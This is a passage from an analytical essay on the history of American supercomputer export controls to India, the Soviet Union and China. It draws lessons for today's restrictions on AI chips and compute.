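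India is the most useful case. In the mid-1980s it wanted a Cray X-MP/24, one of the fastest computers of the time, for weather forecasting. American officials worried that India would use it to design nuclear weapons and missiles. In 1987 they approved the smaller X-MP/14, with one processor instead of two, for a weather center in New Delhi, subject to safeguards against other uses. The machine was running by 1989, and there is no well-known finding that India misused it. A separate request from the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore was stuck in years of argument in Washington, and the sale never went through.

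In 1988, before the Delhi machine was in full use, the Indian government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing to build a supercomputer in India. Its first machine, the PARAM 8000, appeared in 1991. The engineers linked many transputers, British microprocessors designed to work together, instead of copying Cray's custom processor. India later exported some of these machines.

This partly supports the critics. Supervised access did not stop India from starting its own program, which Indian accounts usually attribute to American refusals and restrictions. But India became independent only in building whole systems and kept buying the processors abroad. The PARAM 10000 of 1998 used chips from the American company Sun Microsystems, and PARAM Siddhi-AI, built in 2020, used Nvidia's A100. Chip suppliers therefore kept much of their leverage over India long after suppliers of complete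 supercomputers had lost most of theirs.

The conditions also applied to only one machine. They may have kept the Delhi Cray away from weapons research, but they did not give Washington control over India's weapons program, and India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998.

The Soviet Union bought several American mainframes for civilian work in the 1970s, but in 1977 the Carter administration refused to let it buy a faster one, the Control Data Cyber 76. After the invasion of Afghanistan, the administration suspended high-technology licenses in January 1980 and cut off spare parts for American computers at the Kama River truck plant, whose trucks the Soviet army had used. Computers fail only gradually without spare parts, so this was much weaker than a cloud provider's shut-off. The Soviet Union was also less dependent on American computers because it had been producing its own, modeled on IBM's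 System/360, since the early 1970s. These lagged behind American machines until the country dissolved, which suggests that a buyer can reduce its dependence without catching up.

American computer sales to China began in the 1970s with Control Data machines for geological work. By the late 1990s Chinese buyers had hundreds of high-performance American computers, far too many for resident monitors to watch. In 1999 a House committee led by Representative Christopher Cox concluded that the United States had no effective way to verify how China used them. One Sun computer had been found at a military institute in Changsha, and China returned it after American protests in 1997.

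China built its own machines throughout this period, starting with the Yinhe in 1983, though later ones often used American processors. In 2015 Washington stopped Intel from supplying chips to upgrade the Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer. A year later a new Chinese machine, the Sunway TaihuLight, took first place with processors designed in China. Because a processor takes years to design, the TaihuLight's developers must have started well before the ban. The ban may have brought them more support, but China had prepared to do without Intel's chips while it could still buy them, much as its cloud companies now buy Ascend chips.

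AI compute differs from weather computing in two ways that make supervision less effective today. A weather center runs much the same programs every day, so an unusual job can show up in the logs, while AI developers change their code constantly. A trained model also stays useful after the supplier withdraws, whereas a forecast is soon worthless.

But substitution is harder now than it was for India. Indian engineers could buy good microprocessors on the open market and only had to connect them. Chinese companies can't legally buy the best AI chips, and making comparable ones takes equipment and memory that are also under export controls. China has a far larger chip industry than India had, and Huawei is closing part of the gap, but China has to replace the processors themselves, which India kept importing for 30 years.
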